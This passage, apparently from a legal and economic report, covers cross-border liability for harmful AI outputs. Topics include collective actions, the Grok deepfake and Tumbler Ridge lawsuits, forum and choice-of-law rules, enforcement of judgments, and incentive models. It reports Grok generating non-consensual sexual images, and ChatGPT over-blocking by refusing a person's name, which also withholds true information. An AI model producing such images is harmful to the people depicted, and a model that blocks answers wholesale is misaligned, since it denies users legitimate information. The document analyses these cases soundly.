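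The Netherlands is more attractive to claimants. Since 2020, a foundation or association has been able to claim damages for everyone in a defined group. Dutch residents belong to the group unless they opt out, and foreigners usually have to opt in. If several organisations want to sue over the same events, the court picks one as the exclusive representative. Judges look closely at how such claims are funded, as a case against X (formerly Twitter) shows. The foundation SOMI (2026) sued in August 2024 for all Dutch users over data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech. In May 2026 the Amsterdam court asked for more evidence that SOMI could pay for the case and that its funders did not control it. By SOMI's account, the court was satisfied in October and named it the exclusive representative, more than two years after it sued. The case does not concern AI outputs, but a foundation suing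 for the 2 million users would face the same checks.

It is unclear whether organisations can claim GDPR damages on an opt-out basis. Article 80(2) lets countries authorise organisations to act without a mandate from the people affected, but it does not mention compensation, and recital 142 says that an organisation may not claim compensation for someone without a mandate. Dutch claimants can reply that the later Representative Actions Directive covers the GDPR and permits opt-out claims. Defendants have good reason to keep raising the objection, because opt-in groups are usually far smaller.

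English law has no general opt-out class action, but an old rule lets one person represent others with "the same interest" in a claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, used it to sue Google for secretly tracking more than 4 million iPhone users. He suggested damages of £750 for each user, or about £3 billion in total. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped the case. Under the data protection law of the time, people could get compensation for a breach only if it caused them financial loss or distress, and the tracking had affected users to different degrees. Lord Leggatt suggested that a representative could first obtain a declaration that the company had broken the law, after which individuals could claim for their own losses.

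Lord Leggatt's two stages would suit the injured users quite well, since one ruling on whether the developer was careless could apply to all 200. But the first stage produces no money, so a funder has little reason to pay for it. Group litigation, the usual alternative, requires each person to sign up. The Court of Appeal has since made small data claims somewhat easier by holding in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) that they need not meet a minimum level of seriousness. But courts must still assess each person's damage, which was the obstacle for Lloyd.

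In most Canadian provinces, one member of the group can start a class action, and once a court certifies it, group members who live in the province are included unless they opt out. Lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, and courts can approve outside funders. Ontario also has a public fund that supports cases in return for 10% of the award. To get the case certified, the claimant must show a valid legal claim and questions common to the class. In Ontario those questions must outweigh the individual ones, which would be hard for the 200 injured users to show because each took the drug in different circumstances. The much larger group of unharmed users would have many questions in common but, after *Palmer* and *Babstock*, no valid claim in negligence.

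### Collective cases over Grok's sexualised images

The first successful collective case over AI outputs outside the United States concerns images edited with xAI's Grok. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures on the platform with Grok, and many used it to make real people appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, asked a court to stop the creation of such images, with support from a victims' fund (Offlimits, 2026).

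The Amsterdam District Court (2026) ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. Because the foundation was not seeking damages, it faced a lighter version of the admissibility test that SOMI had to pass and did not have to name the people it represented. The companies told the court that new safeguards had been in place since January. But Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing on 9 March, the same day the companies' lawyers denied in writing that Grok could still make such images. The court found provisionally that the video breached the man's rights under the GDPR because Grok had processed his image without checking whether he consented.

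*The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) explains that xAI and X could not shift responsibility to the users who typed the prompts. The court banned xAI from generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as Grok breaks those bans. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. Under Dutch law such penalties go to the claimant, so they would not compensate the people in the images.

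The people shown in the sexual images have a much better claim to compensation than the users who read a wrong dose. Each image shows an identifiable person, and the factors in the German Facebook ruling point to sums well above €100, because a sexual image is more sensitive than a telephone number and harder to replace or withdraw. A court awarding damages would still have to distinguish a picture that one user made and deleted from one that thousands of people shared. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a court may order a developer to act as well as the platform that deploys its system, but it settles little about developers that only supply a model, because xAI also offers Grok to the public itself.

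In England, the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini images of her, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company over fake Grok* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* that she wants an order for permanent safeguards in Grok. Such an order could protect many other people, but the claim is so far hers alone, so only she would receive any damages.

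American claimants have sought class-wide damages from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes the first proposed class action, which reached a federal court in California on 23 January 2026. A second suit concerns people whose childhood photographs Grok turned into sexual images. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), are asking for punitive damages, which neither the GDPR nor the Representative Actions Directive provides. The class covers only people in the United States, so victims elsewhere would get nothing from a settlement.

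The suit over childhood photographs now also concerns whether a developer is liable for a model that others built on. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs alleging CSAM* (2026), the claimants have added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that it released an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.0, without adequate safeguards. They say that the training data contained explicit material, that companies building on the model could bypass its filters, and that Stability AI later weakened stronger protections after users complained. No one has yet brought those questions to a court outside the United States in a collective case.

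## Where victims can sue and whose law applies

The class suit over Grok's images leaves out people outside the United States. They can bring their own claims against an American developer in its home courts or, often, in their own country. The choice affects how much they can win, which defences the developer has and whether they can collect the money. The largest dispute so far over where to sue follows a school shooting in Canada.

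### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The claimants allege that OpenAI's reviewers thought she posed a credible threat and wanted to alert the police, but that managers overruled them. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police.

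In March the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI for negligence in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, but they soon withdrew the claim. On 29 April their lawyers filed seven suits in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of the Gebalas and other victims' families. Edelson PC (2026), the American firm working on the cases, lists claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Thirty people who had been at the school also sued in California on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government and the school district also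 sued, and by November there were 41 cases (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

Some of the allegations concern ChatGPT's outputs. According to Michigan Public (2026), the April complaints allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the events. Other allegations concern OpenAI's failure to call the police. For both, the evidence about OpenAI's conduct is mostly in California, while the evidence about whether different conduct would have prevented the shooting is mostly in British Columbia.

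### Why the families chose California

In *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026), John Rice, a Vancouver lawyer for the families, explained the choice. In British Columbia, wrongful-death claims mainly replace the financial support the dead person would have provided. Because children don't provide that support, their parents can recover almost nothing. California also compensates parents for the loss of love and companionship.

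Survivors face a cap on damages for pain and suffering, which the Supreme Court of Canada set at C$100,000 in 1978 and inflation has raised to about C$475,000. California generally has no such cap outside medical malpractice. Rice also said that Canada's largest punitive damages award in a civil case was C$1.5 million, and that even ten times as much would not deter a company that had just raised more than $100 billion. The comparison somewhat understates what Gebala could recover in Canada, because the cap does not apply to the cost of her future care or lost earnings, which may be far larger.

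The claimants also want evidence, and American courts allow wide-ranging disclosure before trial. OpenAI refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but she found the reference too vague and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

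By suing in California instead of British Columbia, the families may win higher damages, but they may also face a stronger defence. A court in British Columbia would not apply the First Amendment, which OpenAI argued on 18 November protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. OpenAI also argued that it had no duty to warn the police.

The families might win the right to sue in California and still not get Californian damages. When laws conflict, a Californian judge compares how much ignoring each place's law would undermine that place's policy. In *Hurtado v Superior Court* (1974), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages to the death of a Mexican resident, because the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and the defendants were Californian. The families can argue that British Columbia likewise has no reason to protect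 OpenAI from a large award. But the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California, and in *McCann v Foster Wheeler* (2010) the same court applied Oklahoma law to an asbestos claim because the exposure had happened in Oklahoma.

### OpenAI's motion to send the cases to Canada

OpenAI has opposed the choice of California mainly by invoking forum non conveniens, the doctrine that lets a court decline a case because another country's court is clearly more suitable. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported the motion on 2 September, and OpenAI filed dozens more that month. OpenAI argues that a Californian court has no power to summon the police, doctors, school officials or much of the evidence on causation. It also says the cases raise questions about British Columbia's policing, mental-health care and gun laws, which courts there should decide (Weichel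 (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The families replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs in British Columbia.

An American judge first asks whether the foreign court offers an adequate remedy. If it does, the judge weighs practical matters, such as access to witnesses, and public ones, such as each place's interest in the dispute. The leading case, *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), is unfavourable to the families. After a small plane crashed in Scotland, the representative of the Scottish victims sued the American manufacturers in the United States, admitting that she did so because the law there was more generous. The US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's dismissal of the case. It gave a foreign claimant's choice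 of court less weight than a local's, and held that less generous foreign law normally counts for little unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to no remedy.

Parents whose children died can argue that funeral costs are close to no remedy, but Gebala cannot easily make that argument. Even the parents may struggle with it. In *Lueck v Sundstrand* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California left the victims of a New Zealand plane crash to seek a remedy in New Zealand, although that country's no-fault compensation scheme largely barred them from suing there for damages.

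The families have better support in *Carijano v Occidental Petroleum* (2011), a case about pollution in Peru. The same appeals court revived the case and recognised that California has a significant interest in claims over its own companies' conduct. OpenAI describes that interest as merely general. That description would fit better if OpenAI only had its headquarters in California, but its staff allegedly made the disputed decision there.

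A judge who dismisses a case on this ground can attach conditions, and in *Carijano* the appeals court also faulted the trial judge for imposing none. OpenAI might have to accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts, give up any defence that the claims were filed too late, and produce its documents and employees there. The time limit matters because adults in British Columbia normally have two years to sue, and the American litigation could last longer. The judge might not require OpenAI to promise to pay any Canadian judgment. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, an American court sent the victims' claims to India on several conditions. An appeals court kept the condition that Union Carbide submit to the Indian courts' jurisdiction but removed the condition that it agree to pay whatever they awarded, reasoning that ordinary law already dealt with enforcement.

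Judge Corley had apparently not ruled on the forum motion by 5 December 2026. Her decision will affect how much a developer pays more than whether it is liable, since British Columbia's courts could also hold OpenAI negligent. A developer that only supplied the model could face the same dispute over forum, because American courts can hear claims against a company where it is at home, whether or not it ran the service. But it would have a stronger argument for moving the case to Canada if a Canadian deployer had held the account records and decided whether to report them.

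### When Canadian and English courts take a case

OpenAI took the opposite position in Ontario, where a group of Canadian news publishers sued it in November 2024 for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that an American court should hear the case. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice found that it had jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI can reconcile its two positions by saying that it trained its models outside Canada, whereas the shooting happened in Canada. But the families can fairly respond that in both cases the company objected to the country the claimants chose.

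The Ontario ruling suggests that Canadians can sue an American developer in Canada, but it doesn't decide anything about copyright or false outputs. In *Does OpenAI (ChatGPT) Have a Presence in Canada?*, Stephens recalls earlier cases in which Google and Twitter failed to avoid Canadian courts. Under *Club Resorts v Van Breda* (2012), a claimant needs a recognised link to the province, such as the defendant doing business or committing the tort there. The defendant can then ask for a stay by showing that another court is clearly more appropriate.

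*Moran v Pyle National* (1973) may be the most important Canadian precedent for a developer that only supplies a model. An electrician in Saskatchewan died while changing a light bulb. The bulb's manufacturer had no business in the province, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that the manufacturer had committed the tort there because it could foresee that its bulbs would reach people in Saskatchewan through ordinary trade. A developer that licenses a model to deployers across Canada can similarly foresee that the model will reach people in the provinces where they operate.

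A person defamed by an assistant can sue where somebody read the answer, but the court there may decline to hear the case. In *Haaretz.com v Goldhar* (2018), a Toronto businessman sued an Israeli newspaper in Ontario over an article about how he ran his football club in Tel Aviv. The Supreme Court of Canada stayed the claim because Israel was clearly a more appropriate place to hear it. England's rule is stricter: under section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013, its courts can hear a defamation claim against a company based outside the UK only if England is clearly the most appropriate of all the places where the statement appeared. The man in the running example would probably meet this test if he lived and worked in England and people there had read that he was a fraudster, but an American celebrity would not.

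### The victim's centre of interests in the EU

Judges in the EU have much less discretion to send a case elsewhere. The Brussels Ia Regulation determines which member state's courts may hear a civil claim against a defendant based in the EU. The claimant can always sue in the defendant's home state, and Article 7(2) also lets the victim of a tort sue in the place "where the harmful event occurred".

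The place where harm occurred is hard to identify when anyone can read a statement online. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the EU Court of Justice let victims sue for all of their damage in the country where they have their centre of interests, which is usually where they live. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), the court extended this rule to companies, whose centre of interests is normally where they do most of their business. It also held that only a court able to hear the whole claim can order the removal of online content. Courts in other countries can award damages only for the harm done locally.

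The Munich court applied Article 7(2) in the publishers' case against Google, so the publishers did not have to sue in Ireland, where Google has its European base. The rule suits a public AI overview well, but a private chatbot answer reaches only one user. A developer could argue that the harm occurred only where that user read it. The victim could reply that the assistant gives the answer to anyone who asks, and that the damage to his reputation is greatest where people know him. The EU court has not yet decided which argument is right.

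If the defendant is outside the EU, Brussels Ia mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. German courts then require more than a page being accessible in Germany. In the campaign group Campact's case against xAI, the Hamburg court relied on Grok's post being in German and addressing a German audience. Language is useful evidence, but it is a weaker sign that a company meant to reach Germans when the defendant runs a chatbot than when it publishes a newspaper, because most general-purpose models answer in whatever language the user writes. Local subscriptions, advertising and prices in euros would show more clearly that a company had sought German users. The developer of a model that anyone can download may have none of these, although the company deploying the model probably does.

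A person can avoid some of this by suing under data protection law. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company that controls their data in the country where they live, even if the company is outside the EU. This would help the man called a fraudster if he could show that the developer was responsible for processing his data.

The man who took the wrong dose can sue an EU manufacturer where the injury occurred. He may have more courts to choose from if the manufacturer is American. France, for example, lets residents sue non-EU defendants in French courts simply because they live there. The taxpayer has more trouble using Article 7(2), because the EU court held in *Universal Music* (2016) that the location of the claimant's bank account alone is not enough to establish where a financial loss occurred. She would do better to sue as a consumer.

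### Consumers and forum clauses

Under Articles 17 to 19 of Brussels Ia, consumers can sue a business in their home courts if it directs its activities to their country and the dispute arises from their contract, even if the business is based outside the EU. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a Facebook user could rely on these rules although the service was free, but not that he could use them to bring claims that other users had transferred to him. A taxpayer in Vienna could therefore use the rules to sue her AI assistant's provider in Vienna over her own claim, but not over claims transferred to her by other users.

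Developers' terms often name a court near their headquarters or require arbitration. Under Brussels Ia, if a consumer agreed to a clause naming a foreign court before the dispute arose, the clause can only add to the courts where she may sue. Canadian courts reach a similar result less predictably. In *Douez v Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada refused by four to three to send a British Columbia user's privacy claim to California, although she had accepted a clause choosing California's courts. The majority relied on the unequal bargaining power between her and Facebook and on the importance of privacy rights. Brazil's internet law invalidates standard terms that do not offer Brazilian courts as an option for disputes over services provided in Brazil.

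A forum clause binds only people who agreed to it, not outsiders or users who dealt with the deployer and never accepted the developer's terms. But because those users have no contract with the developer, they cannot use the consumer rules against it and have to rely on the tort rules.

The clause is most likely to bind the deployer, because courts generally enforce such agreements between businesses. A German deployer may therefore have to compensate the patient in Germany and then pursue the developer before an arbitrator in San Francisco, who may disagree with the German court about whose mistake it was.

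### Choosing the applicable law

A court may apply another country's law to a case it hears. In the EU, the Rome II Regulation determines which law governs most torts, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. The general rule, in Article 4, is that courts apply the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, wherever the defendant acted. If an assistant hosted in Virginia gives bad advice to a user in Hamburg and she loses money there, German law will normally apply. If she has a contract with the company, the court may apply the law of the contract to the tort as well. A separate regulation on contracts stops the company from using its terms to remove her basic consumer protections.

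Rome II does not apply to violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. Lawmakers left them out because countries disagreed about press freedom. A false accusation can therefore fall under different laws depending on where the victim sues. German courts apply the law of the place where the defendant acted unless the victim chooses, early in the case, the law of the place where the harm occurred. A German suing an American developer would almost always choose German law to avoid the "actual malice" rule. English courts apply English law to statements read in England. For statements read only abroad, they generally require the claimant to have a case under both English and foreign law.

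Article 5 of Rome II sets a separate rule for product liability. Suppose the man who took the wrong dose lives in Germany. If the defendant is based in another country, the court applies German law as long as the product was marketed in Germany. If it was not, the court applies the law of the country where he acquired the product or, failing that, the country where he was injured, in each case only if the product was marketed there. If the defendant shows that it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of that product, or one of the same type, in the country whose law would otherwise apply, the court applies the law of the defendant's own country.

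A developer that only supplies a model might try to use that exception by arguing that it licensed the model to a company in Texas and never expected it to be used in a German health app. The argument is plausible for a small developer with one customer, but not for one that offers the same model in dozens of countries. Article 5 also does not specify whether "the product" is the app or the model inside it. Several countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, still apply an older Hague convention on product liability, which uses the same kinds of connection in different combinations to determine whose law applies.

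### The reach of the Munich order

The Munich court refused to limit its order against Google to Germany. The refusal fits *Bolagsupplysningen*, in which the EU court treated a request to remove online content as indivisible because people can read the content everywhere. EU law does not forbid worldwide orders, and in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) the EU court left national judges free to make them within the limits of international law.

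The argument from indivisibility is weaker for AI companies, because they are technically better able than website owners to vary their answers by country. The harm to the publishers would still cross the border, because an Austrian customer can read German too. An invented link to a scam also has little value anywhere. An order without territorial limits is harder to justify for statements of opinion, which another country might protect. The Amsterdam court dealing with Grok limited its ban on undressing images to those of people living in the Netherlands, which protected them without deciding what Grok could show of everyone else.

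### Enforcing judgments in the United States

A victim who wins abroad may struggle to collect if the developer's money is in California. The SPEECH Act of 2010 prevents American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court's jurisdiction must also meet American standards. A judgment against an online service must be consistent with Section 230, so enforcement may depend on whether that section covers generated text, which is uncertain.

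In *Trout Point Lodge v Handshoe* (2013), the owners of a Nova Scotia hotel could not enforce a Canadian defamation award against a Mississippi blogger, because Canadian law protected his speech less than US law did and they could not show that they would have won in Mississippi. The SPEECH Act also covers similar claims that allege false speech and harm to reputation, so it would almost certainly cover a German personality-rights judgment over a false AI answer, and it might cover a GDPR claim over the same answer.

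Orders to block content face similar resistance. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove a company's websites from Google's search results worldwide. A federal court in California then barred enforcement of the order in the United States, citing Section 230.

The man who took the wrong dose is in a better position, because the SPEECH Act does not apply to ordinary injury claims. California and most other states have statutes that recognise foreign money judgments if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. These statutes exclude fines and penalties, so a German fine payable to the state would not qualify, but a penalty payable to the claimant, like the one in the Dutch Grok case, might be recognised. In *De Fontbrune v Wofsy* (2016), a copyright dispute over photographs of Picasso's works, the federal appeals court that covers California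 held that a French award payable to the claimant did not fall under this exclusion.

### Enforcement in Europe and local assets

Inside the EU, a judgment from one member state takes effect in the others without a separate procedure. The EU court held in *Realchemie v Bayer* (2011) that even a German fine for disobeying an injunction can be enforced in other member states, so a company could not avoid the Munich order by keeping its money in Dublin. A narrow exception covers judgments that manifestly violate basic principles. In *Real Madrid v Le Monde* (2024), the EU court said that France had to refuse to enforce a Spanish defamation award to the extent that it manifestly breached press freedom. An AI company would find it hard to rely on that ruling, since no journalist wrote its output.

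The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which now applies between the EU and the UK, was meant to make judgments easier to enforce across borders. It excludes interim orders, as well as defamation, privacy and intellectual property, the subjects of most European rulings on AI outputs so far. An English court asked to enforce a Munich defamation judgment would therefore apply common-law rules, which cover only final awards of money and require that the defendant was present in Germany or took part in the case. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

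The Convention does cover personal injury, but one of its main grounds for enforcing such a judgment requires that the act directly causing the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a British developer trained and ran the model in Britain, a patient injured in Germany might not meet that condition. He would then need another connection, such as the developer's agreement to the German court's jurisdiction or a German branch whose activities led to the claim.

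These obstacles make local companies useful defendants. A claimant who wins against an Irish subsidiary can collect anywhere in the EU. If the injured man uses his right to sue an EU importer or authorised representative, he doesn't need to enforce a judgment in America. He must name the right company from the start, because courts treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. After Ecuadorian villagers won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron in Ecuador, they tried to collect the money from the group's Canadian subsidiary. The Court of Appeal for Ontario refused in 2018 because the subsidiary did not owe the debt and its assets did not belong to the parent.

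A developer that only supplies models may have no European subsidiary. If it charges for the models, its European customers owe it money, and a claimant whose judgment is enforceable in a customer's country can usually ask a court there to redirect that customer's payments to the claimant. If it gives the models away, it may have no assets in Europe to seize.

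## What each regime rewards developers for doing

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes will spend money to prevent it, but usually no more than prevention saves the developer. That saving depends on who can sue, for which harms, and whether they can collect. Two countries can therefore award the same damages to the same victim and still push developers towards different precautions.

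### The cost of care and expected liability

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard economic model. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and the harm, so it minimises the same total and chooses that level of care, and the court only has to measure the harm.

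In the earlier example, an assistant's wrong dose injured 200 users, who lost €10 million between them. Suppose the developer expects that loss and could prevent 80% of the injuries by spending €6 million to check every dose against a medicines database. The check would save society €8 million, more than it costs, so the developer ought to do it.

Under strict liability, the developer's decision depends on how many victims recover damages. If 90% do, the developer pays €9 million without the fix and €1.8 million with it. The fix saves €7.2 million, so the developer makes the fix. If only 30% do, the figures are €3 million and €0.6 million. The fix then saves only €2.4 million, so the developer doesn't make it. The fix pays for itself only if the developer has to pay damages for at least 75% of the losses.

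Anything that reduces what victims recover therefore also reduces the care developers take. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided fault for accidents involving generative AI, and about 36% put some of the blame on the AI itself. When they were told that an AI cannot legally be at fault, that blame often moved to the victim or the person using the AI, in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers depending on the counting method. Judges rather than juries decide most injury claims outside the United States, so these percentages don't apply there, but a modest shift of this kind could still matter. If 90% of the victims recovered damages and a court cut each award by a fifth for the victim's own carelessness, the fix would save the developer €5.76 million, slightly less than it costs.

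Developers have the least incentive to prevent harm when each victim's loss is too small to sue over. If wrong tax advice costs 200,000 people €30 each and nobody brings a collective claim, the developer might not spend even €60,000 to prevent the €6 million loss. Shavell proposes raising the damages in successful claims to make up for the claims that are never brought. If 30% of victims recover, a victim who lost €50,000 would have to receive 1/0.3 times that amount, or about €167,000. Courts outside the United States seldom award damages on that basis, so they have to make claims easier to bring and prove instead.

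Lawsuits also cost money. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, the €1.8 million in damages remaining after the fix would cost another €1.8 million to pay out, which nearly cancels the fix's net benefit of €2 million. Costs vary a great deal between countries, but the example shows why a liability rule shouldn't be judged only by the injuries it prevents.

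### When taking care ends liability

Under a fault rule, a careful developer owes nothing, even to people its model still injures. If a court would require the €6 million fix, a developer that makes it removes all of its expected liability rather than 80%.

| Rule | Losses recovered | Liability without the fix | Liability with the fix | Saving | Worth €6 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 90% | €9 million | €1.8 million | €7.2 million | Yes |
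| Strict liability | 65% | €6.5 million | €1.3 million | €5.2 million | No |
| Strict liability | 30% | €3 million | €0.6 million | €2.4 million | No |
| Fault | 90% | €9 million | €0 | €9 million | Yes |
| Fault | 65% | €6.5 million | €0 | €6.5 million | Yes |
| Fault | 30% | €3 million | €0 | €3 million | No |

If victims recovered at the same rate under both rules, a fault rule would give the developer a stronger reason to make this fix. But fewer victims would probably recover under a fault rule, because they would have to prove carelessness. If 90% would recover under strict liability and 50% under a fault rule, the developer would make the fix only under strict liability.

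A fault rule also gives the developer no reason to go beyond what the court requires. Suppose another €500,000 would prevent half of the remaining €2 million in injuries. Under strict liability with 90% recovery, that measure saves the developer €900,000 in damages. Under a fault rule, it saves nothing unless the court knows about the measure and requires it. Much of a model's training is hard for a court to observe, and Shavell (2005) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that a company will neglect any precaution the court cannot observe.

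An ordinary fault rule does not discourage a careful company from doing too much of a risky activity. A developer that has taken the required precautions can offer dosing advice to twice as many people, injure twice as many, and compensate none of them. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those injuries and so consider whether the extra business was worth them. This is usually an argument for strict liability, but it assumes that the company collects the benefits of its activity. A free assistant's correct medical answers mostly benefit its users, so a developer that had to pay for every injury might stop answering questions that are worth answering.

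All of this assumes that everyone knows what the court will require. Suppose every victim sues, but the developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping liability without the fix. Its expected liability falls to €5 million, and the fix now costs more than it saves. Uncertainty can also lead to waste. A developer that has made the fix but still has an even chance of losing expects to pay €1 million for the remaining injuries. It would spend €800,000 on audits and paperwork that prevented no injuries if they guaranteed a win.

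Franzoni, an economist at the University of Bologna, nevertheless thinks that when the science is uncertain, negligence is well suited to systematic harms with many victims, such as those from design defects and inadequate warnings. A flaw in a widely used model fits that description. His argument is about who should bear an uncertain risk as well as who should prevent it, and it is weaker when the developer can measure its model's error rate and users cannot.

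### Fast corrections and filters on names

Injunctions and duties that begin after notice give a developer a strong reason to avoid repeating a false answer about a person, but little reason to prevent it in the first place. In Germany, a developer may have to pay legal fees over the first false answer, while repeating it after a court order can lead to a large fine. China's notice rule has a similar effect in reputation claims. A sensible developer would therefore invest in reading complaints quickly and suppressing the answers they concern. Grünecker already advises AI companies to trace outputs to their sources and set up procedures for investigating complaints.

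The easiest way for a developer to suppress an answer about a person is often to block the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write "Brian Hood", the name of the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI. Such a block protects the mayor but also prevents the service from answering questions about anyone else with his name. It can also hide true information that the public has good reason to want, such as a politician's criminal conviction. Because a developer can be held liable for a false statement but loses very little by withholding a true one, it will tend to block too much.

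Courts can reduce over-blocking by requiring narrower corrections. The Munich court requires Google to compare an answer with its sources, which lets Google keep whatever the sources support. China's requirement of preliminary evidence should discourage complaints about true statements. Competition also helps a little, since users can leave an assistant that refuses too many questions. But no claimant sues over a missing answer, and a company handling thousands of complaints may find careful comparison more expensive than blocking. The over-blocking objection is strongest against a rule that makes the developer liable before any complaint, because the developer would have to guess which names to avoid.

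A developer that only supplies the model gains less from either kind of correction as long as courts direct their orders at the deployer. If German courts treated the developer as an indirect disturber, it would start building tools for its customers to make these corrections.

### Common practice in China and foreseeability in England

The Hangzhou court's test rewards a provider for being about as reliable as the market average. If most rivals already check doses against a database, a provider that doesn't is exposed to the full claim. If hardly any do, a provider faces no liability for leaving the check out and gains nothing by spending €6 million on it, even though the check would leave society €2 million better off. Each company can therefore wait for the others to act, and one that moves first may even help raise the standard by which courts later judge it.

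Chinese law requires providers to keep prohibited content out altogether, which it does not require for ordinary mistakes. A safety project that catches a banned statement is therefore likely to save a Chinese provider more than an equally expensive one that corrects a mistake about a train time or a tax rule. The Supreme People's Court's reference to what was technically possible will push developers beyond average accuracy only if courts use it against a company that matched its rivals.

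English negligence law rewards a developer for keeping its model's intended uses narrow, since the developer can then leave the testing of other uses to deployers. The developer may also learn less about its own model, because the law gives it a reason not to run internal evaluations. If one found frequent dosing errors, for example, a claimant could use the result against the developer.

Evidence from American medical devices suggests that public information about harm attracts lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines a programme that, from 1999 to 2019, let manufacturers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions to the US regulator in bulk. About 5.8 million of these reports never appeared in the public database. Products with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, but additional hidden reports made no difference.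 People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies used the programme mainly to save work and seldom to hide serious incidents. The finding therefore shows that companies have something to gain from keeping harm quiet, but not that they avoid learning about it.

A court can stop rewarding developers for ignorance by treating a failure to test an obvious use, such as questions about medicines, as careless in itself. That would have less effect on a company that only supplies the model, as long as English courts expect the deployer to test it.

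### Covered injuries and rare faults at scale

Strict liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive rewards a developer for reducing injuries by any means that works, whether or not its competitors do the same. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects also reward keeping good records. Since component makers are liable too, a developer that only supplies its model to other companies has the same reasons to take care, at least for flaws in the model itself.

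The directive gives developers an incentive to prevent only the harms it lists. Suppose the developer can spend €6 million to prevent either 80% of the €10 million in harm from overdoses or 80% of €10 million in losses from wrong tax advice. Society would benefit equally from either. If victims recover 90% of their losses under the directive, preventing overdoses saves the developer €7.2 million, while preventing tax losses saves it nothing under the directive and perhaps a little under national law. The developer will therefore work on preventing overdoses before tax errors or damage to reputations. Brazil's consumer law distorts this choice much less because it also covers financial and non-financial harm.

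Mass damages draw developers' attention to faults that are too rare to notice in a single conversation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a rough calculation of this sort for copyright claims over GPT-4 Turbo. It multiplies the share of suspicious prompts, the share that concern copyright, the model's failure rate, the number of queries and the likely loss, and arrives at about $10,000 a year. On a platform with a million daily users, the estimate rises to between $1 million and $10 million, which might justify hiring a team of engineers, whereas $10,000 would not justify hiring one. These are estimates to the nearest power of ten, based on American claims, so they illustrate the effect of scale better than they predict what any developer would pay.

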